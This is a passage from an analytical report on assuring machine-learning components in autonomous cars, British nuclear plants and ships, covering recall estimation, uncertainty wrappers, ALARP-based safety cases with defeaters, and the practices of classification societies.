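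Mislabelled situations are a more serious weakness. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day evidence into other situations to imitate a car that misjudges the weather. They concluded that this makes the situations look more alike but does not produce falsely precise results. For rare situations, their formulas imply something worse. If 1% of the people from clear days ended up in the foggy-dawn count, that would add 42 people, of whom the detector would have found about 27. The estimated recall would become

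(5 + 27 + 1) / (22 + 42 + 2) = 50%,

twice the original figure, and the stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate would be both wrong and more confident.

Dividing observations between situations does not solve this, because the method divides a miss according to how likely each kind of weather is and does not account for misses being more common in fog. Suppose a car's estimate is 50% fog and 50% clear air. If recall is 25% in fog and 65% in clear air, a miss has a 68% chance of having happened in fog, but CUBICS would assign half of it to each, an error that more data would not remove.

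The researchers also report that their overall figure for people has the same value as the simple average but 21 times the uncertainty. They take this as a sign that the average is overconfident, which is doubtful. If the photographs are a random sample of the conditions in which the car will drive, the narrow range for the average is statistically sound, however much the situations differ. The average misleads when engineers apply it to a single situation or to a different mix of situations. The separate estimates address this problem directly, while a wider range around the overall figure does little to help.

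Defining situations in more detail would make the estimates more relevant but leave less data for each. Ten properties with two values each give 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in the test would average 24 per situation, about as many as in the foggy dawns. To remedy this, Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also note that CUBICS never discounts old observations, so a detector whose performance declines would still benefit from its earlier results. They add that the overall figure leaves out situations nobody has listed.

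### Uncertainty wrappers

An older method, the uncertainty wrapper, also relates the chance of error to the situation, but gives the result to the car while it drives. The wrapper is added around a trained model without needing access to its internal workings. It uses separate information about the conditions, such as readings from a rain sensor, and a decision tree sorts each case into a group with similar conditions. For each group, engineers have already used labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. A second check estimates whether the model is being used outside the conditions it was meant for.

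A wrapper usually derives its groups from the data, using a tree to find the divisions that best separate easy cases from hard ones, whereas in CUBICS engineers choose the groups. A tree can find a combination of factors that no engineer suspected, but only if those factors are among its inputs and the data contain enough examples.

The two methods also treat scarce data differently. For the counts above, a wrapper with 95% confidence would give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 36% on clear days, 91% in fog at dawn or dusk, and 100% for the single truck in fog at night. A planner that received the 100% bound could slow down or hand over to a fallback, whereas the CUBICS estimate of 33% recall might make the detector seem somewhat useful. A group with *n* cases and no errors would get a bound of about 3/*n*, as in a clean-run test.

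A bound that becomes pessimistic when data are lacking is the safer choice for deciding what to do in the next second. CUBICS is better suited to deciding where a fleet may operate and what to test next, because it shows whether a poor figure reflects many failures or little evidence. Neither method can predict which image in a group will produce an error. Even in the best group, the wrapper would give the same bound to images of a person in dark clothing and a person in a bright jacket, unless clothing were one of its factors.

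### Deployment while uncertainty remains

Estimates of this kind improve with use, so regulators must decide whether a car may go on the road before the estimates are good. Burton and McDermid propose allowing deployment if the residual risk is acceptable at the start, then requiring everyone involved to keep it acceptable while reducing the uncertainty.

Before approval, the developer and the regulator would consider how hard the task is to specify and test. Recognising speed-limit signs to warn a driver leaves much less uncertainty than detecting pedestrians for a car that drives itself through a city. The developer would also set measurable indicators of risk, with a baseline from comparable existing systems. The regulator then has three options. It can apply existing standards, perhaps by restricting the car to functions and places that those standards cover. It can accept other measures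 if the developer shows that they achieve equivalent safety. Or it can prohibit the system.

After approval, monitoring continues at three levels. The car monitors its own condition and surroundings. The manufacturer and operator compare what happens on the road with the assumptions in the assurance case, and if the two no longer match, they restrict the operating conditions or change the system. The regulator watches for differences between predicted and actual risk across the industry. If one manufacturer has too many accidents, the regulator works with that company. If all manufacturers do, the technical rules may be inadequate and need changing.

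One objection is that the public bears the risk while the industry learns. Pedestrians do not agree to take part and may gain nothing from the product. Burton and McDermid do not fully answer this. They want indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt, such as how often human operators intervene, but concede that these are difficult to define. That concession strengthens the objection, because most of the signals available to a regulator arrive after the harm.

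European bodies have discussed a target of one hazardous event per 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, covers 3 million hours a year, so it would have about 0.3 events a year at the target rate and about three if the true rate were ten times higher. Three events in one year would be strong evidence of a problem, since the chance of this at the target rate is less than 0.4%, but that evidence would come only after the three events had happened.

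A fleet of 100,000 cars would produce the same evidence in a few days. If the regulator then took three months to act, the large fleet would have about 75 more events and the small one fewer than one. This is a good reason to deploy in stages and let the fleet grow only as fast as the authorities can respond. Staging doesn't remove the objection, because a small fleet that meets the target would need about ten years without an event to show with 95% confidence that it does. A regulator that lets the fleet grow sooner accepts some risk on the public's behalf.

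Some of the learning can take place in shadow mode, when the component cannot hurt anyone. In the next stage, a human driver can protect the public, but a driver who rarely has to intervene may become inattentive. Neither stage can reveal everything about how a car behaves in traffic once it is in control, because other road users react to what it does.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that human drivers also kill people, so delay could lead to deaths too. This is a serious argument if the new cars are safer, but it is uncertain whether they are. Burton and McDermid also doubt that a simple comparison with existing accident rates is ethically sufficient, because systematic errors by machines differ from human mistakes. A car could reduce deaths overall and still be more dangerous than a human driver to people in dark clothing at night. They therefore want risk limits for particular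 scenarios. To check these limits, regulators would need separate estimates for each scenario, like those CUBICS provides, and enough data from rare situations to make the estimates meaningful.

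## Assurance cases for AI in British nuclear regulation

Burton and McDermid would let a car maker depart from existing standards if it could show equivalent safety by other means. British nuclear law gives licensees, the companies that run nuclear sites, similar freedom in most matters. A licensee must convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that its plant is safe, and the plant may include a component that nobody can explain.

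### Goals instead of rules

Most British nuclear safety law sets out what a licensee must achieve and leaves the method open. The government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* states the underlying principle that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. They must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and risk reduced this far is usually called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have long taken this to mean that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The remaining risk must also be tolerable. According to ONR's guidance, ALARP applies only to duties that the law qualifies with the "reasonably practicable" wording, and a court may ultimately decide whether a licensee has complied.

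The licensee argues its position in a safety case. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that the case may take account of risks over the plant's whole lifetime, which can favour AI. For example, a robot that sorts old radioactive waste adds a risk now, but it may remove a larger one by emptying an ageing building years earlier. ONR also accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a while, provided the risk stays tolerable and ALARP throughout. A licensee can add protective measures during early operation and remove them later if experience shows they are unnecessary.

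None of this requires anyone to explain how a component works. ONR calls its approach technology neutral, so AI is acceptable if the licensee can justify it adequately. But ALARP involves comparing options, which requires some estimate of the risk that the AI adds. ONR acknowledges that incomplete requirements make AI failures hard to identify and that there is often little real-world data to compare. A licensee can omit the estimate only if the plant stays safe whatever the component does.

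### How Adelard classifies AI

ONR commissioned research on these problems from Adelard, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, finalised on 4 March 2026, classifies AI by how it learns, whether it keeps learning in service, and what people use it for. The uses range from language models that summarise plant data to robots that clean up old sites. Adelard mostly considers models that no longer learn, because if a model were still learning, a licensee would have to show that every possible future change is safe.

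Adelard also distinguishes four levels of autonomy. The table lists them with the relative risk that Adelard assigns to each in a companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Supplies facts that staff interpret | Finding plant documents | Low |
| Advice | Suggests an action or highlights something | Pointing out a person on a security camera | Low |
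| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits | Adjusting the flow through a pipe | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex actions | A vehicle that chooses its own route | High |

The ratings are only a starting point. Adelard warns that an advisory system can still pose a high risk if it misleads staff about a critical operation.

British nuclear practice expects a computer-based system to be supported by both "production excellence", which is evidence that it was developed well, and "independent confidence building measures", which are checks of the finished system by people outside the development team. Adelard finds that AI weakens both. Developers have few settled practices to follow, and independent assessors can often do little more than test a trained model as a black box.

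Adelard claims that AI components cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. It also claims that nobody can show that they do. The second claim is much better supported, since a network could be extremely reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Both claims have the same effect on a safety case, because a licensee can only take credit for reliability it can demonstrate.

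Adelard does not expect explanations to fill the gap. It accepts that people can follow simple models such as decision trees, but holds that current methods cannot give a meaningful reason for a complex model's output. It also advises against relying on the confidence values that many models produce during operation, because there is little evidence that they match the probability that the model is right. This caution is justified for unfamiliar inputs but too sweeping for familiar ones, on which Valentin and colleagues' runway network was close to calibrated.

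### Three ways to justify an unexplained component

Adelard therefore applies the burden of proof to what it calls the AI-modulated system rather than to the model. This system includes the training data, monitors, staff and procedures around the model. A licensee can then make one or more of three claims.

The first argument is that the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI. For example, a model might adjust control settings within a range where engineers have shown every combination to be safe. Nobody needs to understand the model to accept this argument. But as Adelard notes, the same argument would hold for a random number generator, so the licensee must also show that the AI is useful enough to justify choosing it over conventional equipment.

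The second claim is that something else prevents the harm, such as a person or one of the guards described earlier for a taxiing aircraft. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. It also describes AI faults as "pathologies" that staff diagnose from symptoms. A wrong but plausible output may have no symptoms, in which case supervision offers little protection.

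The third is that the AI prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker receives 0.1 millisieverts of radiation each time he does a job. A robot could do it instead, but whenever it gets stuck, the people who retrieve it receive 2 millisieverts in total. The robot reduces the overall dose if it gets stuck on fewer than one job in 20 (0.1 / 2). About 60 trial jobs without a failure would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. This kind of argument may therefore need only modest reliability, which testing can establish. The argument still has to cover the robot's other failures, such as dropping what it carries.

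The route map grades systems by what a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The grades omit how often failures happen, because Adelard considers this hard to determine for AI. A system that fails daily could get the same grade as one that fails once in a century. The table can help a regulator decide where to look first, but it can't show that a risk is ALARP.

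Adelard wants the industry to start with AI systems that pose minimal risk, then move to systems that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits. After that, the industry would adopt systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures are tolerable, and finally a few safety-critical systems under tight constraints. Adelard expects AI in control rooms to become justifiable only in the last phase of its plan, which covers years three to ten, and judges that the industry is still early in the first phase.

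### Trials with welds and waste

Adelard illustrates its framework with short examples but does not complete any of them. ONR went further in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and licensees worked through planned applications before anyone asked for permission to use them. They built mock assurance cases around three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

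In one application, AI would inspect X-ray images of welds for defects such as pores. A radiographer would review the images with serious defects but only a sample of those the AI cleared. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. The smallest test that can show this has 29 defects and no misses, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

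A system that meets this target could still miss one defect in ten. If it cleared ten defective welds and the radiographer reviewed a random 5% of the cleared images, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The sample is therefore a weak safeguard for individual welds, though over time it could show that the AI was getting worse. The developers also train and test the models without images of normal welds, so their results give little indication of how often the AI would raise false alarms.

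Another system would sort radioactive waste. AI would pick out certain items, and a conventional gamma detector would then check how radioactive they are. The present manual process sends no items to the wrong category, and the aim is to match that, but the AI currently detects only about 80% of the items. If the gamma detector checks only what the AI has picked out, it can correct a false identification but cannot find an item that the AI overlooked. An overlooked item costs money if it stays with the more hazardous waste, but could cause harm if it goes with the less hazardous waste.

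A third system would film drops of sludge to judge how runny it is and advise staff how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary aim is to judge at least two of every three drops correctly. If the AI judged 80% of drops correctly and its errors were independent, about 90% of sets of three would meet this aim. But the AI is likely to make similar errors on three drops of the same sludge in the same light, so the true figure could be lower.

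Based on limited information, ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. It did not determine whether any of the systems could meet its safety requirements.

### What ONR has adopted

ONR's settled position is that its existing goal-setting regime applies to AI and that the licensee remains legally accountable even if it buys the AI from a supplier. ONR (2024) reports that its own steps include forming a team of inspectors for AI and updating its guidance for inspectors. That year it also agreed high-level principles with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators.

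Adelard's autonomy levels, three claims and risk grades remain advice. ONR published both documents as research reports. Adelard's plan leaves revising the Safety Assessment Principles, ONR's main guide for judging safety cases, to a later phase. The sandbox findings are not a formal regulatory position either, and a separate team would assess any real system. Some of the advice is consistent across the projects, though. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) had already recommended introducing AI in phases to build confidence and experience.

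In its summary of Adelard's work, ONR agrees that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. However, it now sees signs that the right system design may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications, which it does not name.

### A small case with its doubts included

An assurance case has three basic parts: a claim about the system, evidence that supports the claim, and an argument that explains why the evidence is good enough. A case with only these parts contains only reasons to agree, so engineers can add defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They look for evidence that answers each defeater, or narrow the claim. If neither works, the defeater stays in the case as residual doubt, with a reason for accepting it.

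Suppose a plant wants AI to flag anomalies in vibration and temperature data from its cooling pumps. Staff would decide how to respond, and the existing alarms and automatic shutdown would remain. The main claim is that the plant will be at least as safe with the AI as without it. Three smaller claims support this (all the figures are invented):

1. The AI cannot interfere with the alarms or the shutdown system. The evidence is the wiring plan, which shows that it runs on a separate computer.
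2. The AI detects at least 70% of developing faults. The evidence is that it detected 41 of 50 past faults that its developers had kept out of training, which supports this figure with 95% confidence.
3. Staff will continue to find faults that the AI misses. The evidence is the training programme and the schedule of inspections.

One defeater for the first claim is that the AI reads its data from the same network as the alarms, so a burst of requests could delay an alarm. The engineers fit a one-way link that carries data out of the alarm network. They then overload the AI's computer and confirm that every alarm still arrives on time. These steps answer the defeater without anyone having to explain the model.

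A defeater for the third claim is that staff may inspect the pumps less carefully after years of useful warnings. Before the AI arrives, they find 80% of developing faults during inspections. If they find a share *h* of the faults that the AI misses, then

share of faults found = 0.7 + 0.3 × *h*.

If *h* stays at 80%, the total rises to 94%. If *h* falls below a third, the total drops below the 80% of faults that the plant found without the AI.

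Nobody can know today what *h* will be in five years, so this defeater remains as residual doubt. The plant accepts this doubt because the automatic shutdown still works and because regular drills, in which supervisors hold back the AI's warnings, will show whether *h* is falling. This justification is incomplete, since switching off the AI would not immediately restore the skills that staff had lost. Engineers could express the doubt in numbers, as Herd and Burton did with belief and uncertainty, but they do not yet have the data to calculate those numbers.

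A real case would contain many more defeaters. An obvious one for the second claim is that the next fault may not resemble any of the 50 on record.

### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that someone who accepts an assurance case containing explicit doubts can still know that the system is safe, though not with certainty. Their example is an AI that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator.

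Kaas and Habli start from the view that "acceptably safe" describes a fact. People make a value judgement when they decide how many wrong predictions are acceptable, but whether the system meets that limit is a factual question. Someone can know the answer if it is true and they reached it by a reliable process, such as reading and understanding sound test results. Requiring a reliable process excludes lucky guesses. But a safety case is an informal argument, and its evidence is defeasible, meaning that later findings can overturn it, so the conclusion may be false even if everyone reasoned carefully. Kaas and Habli call what a safety case provides "fallible knowledge" and think that nothing stronger is possible for AI in practice.

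If the ventilator system later proves unsafe, the hospital had good reasons to believe it was safe but never knew that it was. On the day of approval, the hospital cannot tell whether it knows the system is safe or only has good reasons to believe so. This is a strong argument for continuing to look for contrary evidence after approval, and for treating a revised safety case as normal rather than as an admission of failure.

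The same reasoning applies to conventional software, whose requirements may be wrong. AI differs because little is known about how reliable the process is. ONR says that good practice for nuclear AI is still emerging and that extensive use has not yet validated it. So by Kaas and Habli's standard, a careful safety case for AI may at present justify a belief in its safety without amounting to knowledge.

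Their separation of facts from values also fits British law imperfectly. Under ALARP, nobody sets the whole limit on risk in advance. The licensee has to judge within the safety case whether the cost of another safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and that is partly a value judgement that test results cannot settle.

### When good writing hides weak evidence

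People who write a safety case usually want approval, so they tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Clear structure and confident prose can then make a weak case look strong. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that work on the safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that 40% of the hazards were still open.

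Language models make the problem worse. Adelard lists writing safety cases among their possible nuclear uses, and warns that the models produce plausible but wrong text. A polished document used to be at least some sign that its writers had spent time on the subject, but it is a less reliable sign when a model may have written it.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the alternatives also hide weaknesses. Compliance with a standard rests on an argument too, and Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the one behind DO-178C before anyone could examine it. Kaas and Habli add that older, rule-based regulation encouraged people to tick boxes without understanding the risks. An explicit case at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

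Defeaters also help, because they make authors look for reasons they might be wrong. Authors can still choose defeaters that are easy to answer, so it is better if someone who gains nothing from approval writes some of them. An independent critic of the pump case might ask why the developers chose those 50 faults, and whether they had tried other models on them first.

These replies are good reasons to keep safety cases, but they do not make weak evidence stronger. With an unexplained model, the most important defeater may be a kind of failure that neither the safety case's writers nor its critics have imagined. A reviewer can guard against persuasive writing by first considering what each piece of evidence supports on its own. For example, detecting 41 of 50 past faults supports a detection rate of at least 70% for similar faults, and no argument can justify claiming 99% from that result.

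## How ship classification societies assess machine learning

Shipowners deal largely with private classification societies, whereas nuclear licensees make their safety case to a public regulator. These societies write technical rules for ships, inspect ships against them and issue certificates. Shipbuilders, owners and equipment makers pay them for this work. Insurers usually want a valid class certificate before they cover a ship. Many flag states, the countries that register ships, let the societies carry out official inspections for them. For autonomous ships, flag and coastal states keep the ultimate responsibility for approval, according to IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping*.

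The societies have had to develop their own methods for assessing machine learning. *VerifAI*, by Stach, Koch and colleagues, points out that current maritime regulations and audits do not cover machine learning and that the systems may be black boxes. Bureau Veritas, a large French society, lists the documents and measurements it wants, while DNV, a large Norwegian one, describes how to build an argument.

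### What Bureau Veritas asks for

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), known as NI692, contains recommendations rather than binding rules. It covers systems that keep learning in service, which EASA does not accept. It excludes language models, cybersecurity, any use that the AI Act prohibits, and the integration of a learned component into a larger system. The last exclusion is a serious gap because the equipment and people around a network provide much of the protection against its errors.

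Developers first classify the system under the AI Act as minimal, limited or high risk. They then grade the severity of each hazard as low, medium or high "if possible", with no limits on probability. Two other scales describe automation, from A0 (people do everything) to A4 (the system acts alone), and human oversight, from H1 (a person starts every action) to H4 (people step in only after an incident).

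These scales are easy to misapply. In one example, Bureau Veritas grades a tool as A0 and H4, although the tool recommends maintenance and an operator checks its recommendations. Under Bureau Veritas's own definitions, a system that makes recommendations is A1, and H4 means that nobody monitors the system. The grades also have less effect than in aviation, where a higher assurance level means more work. Under NI692, the risk class affects how often a system logs its operation, but every developer submits the same 18 documents.

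Some of these documents describe the operating conditions and what happens outside them. In one example, a ship that steers itself needs visibility of more than 2 nautical miles. If a camera fails, the system switches to a simpler model and the ship slows down. If several sensors fail, the crew takes over. If the system cannot reach a safe condition even then, it shuts down and alerts a control centre ashore.

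In other documents, developers record where the data came from and any known biases, such as a shortage of night images. The training data should represent real conditions "as far as possible", and no case may appear in both the training data and another data set. Bureau Veritas sets no minimum for night images or any other condition.

The developer evaluates the model for eight properties, including performance, robustness, confidence and explainability. The operator then tests the whole system in real conditions and checks that the crew can stop it, which in the example must take no more than one second. NI692 describes how Bureau Veritas reviews these results but does not describe any test that Bureau Veritas runs itself, whereas TÜV Austria's method requires a statistical test on independent samples.

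### Scores without margins of error

Developers choose the metrics and the acceptable scores, and must justify both. Bureau Veritas may reject those limits for use in service, and warns that a maximum error rate of 30% may not be good enough. The table shows Bureau Veritas's example results for a network that detects vessels and obstacles.

| Test | Required score | Score | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
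| Accuracy on test images | 0.90 | 0.905 | Not given |
| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on images altered to mislead the network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on images unlike the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Bureau Veritas treats all four results as acceptable, although the three lowest scores are below the requirement. If one of these scores came from a single kind of weather, the network would not meet its requirement in that weather.

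The first result may also be due to chance. If the test used 1,000 images, a network with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90 would score at least 0.905 about 32% of the time. With a score of 0.905, the test would need about 9,700 images to establish with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is above 0.90. The evaluation report does not have to include a margin of error.

The treatment of uncertainty has a similar weakness. In one in-service example, the network's confidence in its outputs must be at least 80%, but nobody has to check whether that confidence is calibrated. Bureau Veritas also recommends confidence thresholds against hallucinations, but it defines these as false outputs "often presented with high confidence", and a threshold would let the high-confidence ones through.

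NI692 does not name a certificate for developers who follow it. Bureau Veritas has so far granted "approval in principle", an early review of a design.

### DNV's structured argument

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), or RP-0671, is a recommended practice for all industries. The DNV researcher Hafver (2025) explains in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* that RP-0671 sets requirements for the assurance process. Developers work out the requirements for each system separately. The result is an assurance case much like those in British nuclear regulation.

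DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a claim that a ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. Engineers split this into two smaller claims, that the vision model can handle reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in the same conditions. They support each with tests, simulations and monitoring logs. According to Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, RP-0671 also has guidance on calculating how uncertainty about a component affects a claim about the whole system, and on judging the strength of the knowledge behind a claim.

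DNV divides assurance into modules and uses "assurance contracts" to keep them consistent, so a change should require new evidence only for the modules it affects. For example, collision-avoidance software may rely on a detector to report vessels at 2 nautical miles. If a retrained detector still does so, the engineers can keep their evidence for the avoidance software. But if the new detector also raises more false alarms at night, and the contract does not cover false alarms, the crew may start to ignore it without the problem appearing in any module's evidence. DNV stresses that hazards can arise from interactions between parts, so how much evidence engineers can reuse depends on how complete the contracts are.

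DNV (2026) argues in its statement on trustworthy AI that assuring a system once is not enough, because models, data and operating conditions change. It wants developers to monitor systems in real time, update the evidence regularly and re-evaluate the risks. In 2023 DNV had gone further, warning that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. That could be true of a network that learns in service, but a fixed network does not change when its camera records a new image. The better reason for continuous assurance is that conditions around the network change, as when a ship visits an unfamiliar port, a lens wears or a crew starts to rely too heavily on the system.

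*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, describes continuous assurance that doesn't require constantly repeating every test. It combines continuous monitoring with scheduled reviews, independent retests of the controls and monitors, and reassessment after particular events. Each authorisation has an expiry date and a list of conditions that would invalidate it, so an operator who let the evidence go out of date would risk losing permission to use the system.

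### When nobody can explain the model

Bureau Veritas wants developers to evaluate explainability, for example with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Developers set the acceptable score themselves. One of Bureau Veritas's sample risk assessments lists a black-box model as a cause of poor interpretability. The remedies it lists are to train operators to interpret the outputs and to make the model "fully understandable by all operators".

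The second remedy probably allows an unexplained model if the crew understand its outputs and limits, can override it and have a working fallback. A literal reading is less plausible because it would rule out almost every deep network, including the one in Bureau Veritas's own example documents. NI692 sets no level of severity above which an opaque model is unacceptable, whereas EASA has excluded the highest assurance levels.

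According to Operations Engineer, DNV treats explainability as one of several characteristics whose importance depends on how people use the system. Hafver lists "gaps in knowledge" among the challenges of AI and presents an approach based on risk and uncertainty as the solution. A developer can therefore rely on evidence other than explainability, if it supports the claims about the whole ship. This is more coherent than requiring every operator to understand the model, but the assessor must still judge how much evidence is enough.

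### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or performance. Operators can look for changes in the inputs, such as darker camera images, without knowing the correct outputs. To measure the error rate, they need reviewed recordings or a second source of data, such as the radio transponders on other ships.

In Bureau Veritas's example log, the maximum error rate is 8% and the measured rate is 6.4%. Suppose an operator checks a random sample of outputs each month and orders a review if more than 8% are wrong. The usefulness of this rule depends on the sample size.

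| Outputs checked | Chance of a review if the true rate is still 6.4% | Chance of a review if it has risen to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 19% | 68% |
| 500 | 6% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Rare conditions need their own thresholds, even when the sample is large. If 2% of the outputs are produced in fog and the error rate in fog rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises only from 6.4% to 7.2%, which is too small an increase to trigger a review.

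The example log contains another kind of failure that thresholds miss. In heavy rain, radar noise caused a false collision warning, and the crew switched to manual control. The error rate, confidence and response time for that hour were all within their limits. A separate report of the event revealed the problem and recommended retraining the model on noisy data.

When a score crosses its limit, an automatic safeguard should respond, for instance by alerting the operator or suspending autonomous actions. Bureau Veritas may also require a new risk assessment after a significant loss of performance or a change of environment. Every update must go through evaluation and validation again, but NI692 requires a new approval only if the update affects the stated operating context. A retrained network could therefore enter service under the old approval, even though it may make different errors.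 Under DNV's approach, the update itself is a reason to revisit the assurance case, so engineers would have to check whether the old evidence about fog still applies.

### Systems assessed so far

HiNAS Control, from the South Korean company Avikus, has progressed furthest. It detects nearby vessels and obstacles and steers the ship to avoid them. Avikus (2025) announced that DNV had certified the system's design in June 2025 under a 2021 guideline for autonomous ships. *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reports that DNV granted type approval, which covers the product itself, in April 2026.

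Avikus reports that DNV examined collision avoidance, alarms, displays and control of the ship, but does not give error rates or the number of tests. Shipowners can now install the system on different types of vessel without further verification. This is hard to reconcile with DNV's principle that assurance depends on context, because a detector that works well on the open ocean may perform worse in a harbour full of small fishing boats.

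Three other systems have only approval in principle:

- DNV approved AUTONOMAST, a kit from ST Engineering that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, reports that the review covered remote supervision, fallbacks and faults, and found no significant technical barriers. It does not permit operation on every vessel or mission.
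- Bureau Veritas approved GAMA, navigation software from Greenroom Robotics. Bureau Veritas (2026) describes a design-level assessment under its guidelines for autonomous shipping, which are separate from NI692.
- Bureau Veritas also approved a machine-learning system from Wison New Energies for floating oil and gas production vessels. Offshore's *Wison's FPSO machine learning system gets AiP from Bureau Veritas* reports that it complies with the society's machine-learning requirements at the concept stage, but includes no test results.

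ST Engineering's vessels had completed more than 10,000 hours in the Singapore Strait by 2024. Even if they had no serious failures in that time, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 3,300 hours.

### Who pays the certifier

A society that fails a system may lose the client to a competitor, so it has a financial interest in passing systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client brings in €1 million of business and that a wrongly approved system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the society €50 million. The expected cost of wrongly approving the system is €0.5 million, half of what the society gains by keeping the client. This deterrent weakens as accidents become less likely. This does not show that any society has passed an unsafe system, but negotiable thresholds and unpublished results would make leniency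 hard to detect.

The societies also work closely with the companies they assess. Bureau Veritas (2025) announced an agreement with Wison to explore AI for production vessels and to develop technical standards for them. It also approved Wison's system in principle. Avikus and DNV spent more than three years defining the safety requirements for Avikus's product. Some cooperation is unavoidable while standards are missing, as in ONR's sandbox, but ONR is a public regulator and keeps its real assessments separate from the sandbox.

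Accreditation, in which an outside body checks a certifier's competence and impartiality, offers some protection. DNV is accredited to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard concerns how an organisation manages its AI, which RP-0671 excludes, so the accreditation does not cover DNV's judgement of a particular network. A 2009 EU regulation sets stricter rules for societies that do official work for member states. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control these societies, and the societies may not depend substantially on one company for revenue. These rules limit the influence of any single client, but the societies still depend on clients as a group.

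Liability is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost with a ship that its surveyor had allowed to sail. Societies' contracts also commonly limit their liability to clients. Insurers and flag states could more easily question a pass if societies published their thresholds, the number of test cases and the failures they found.
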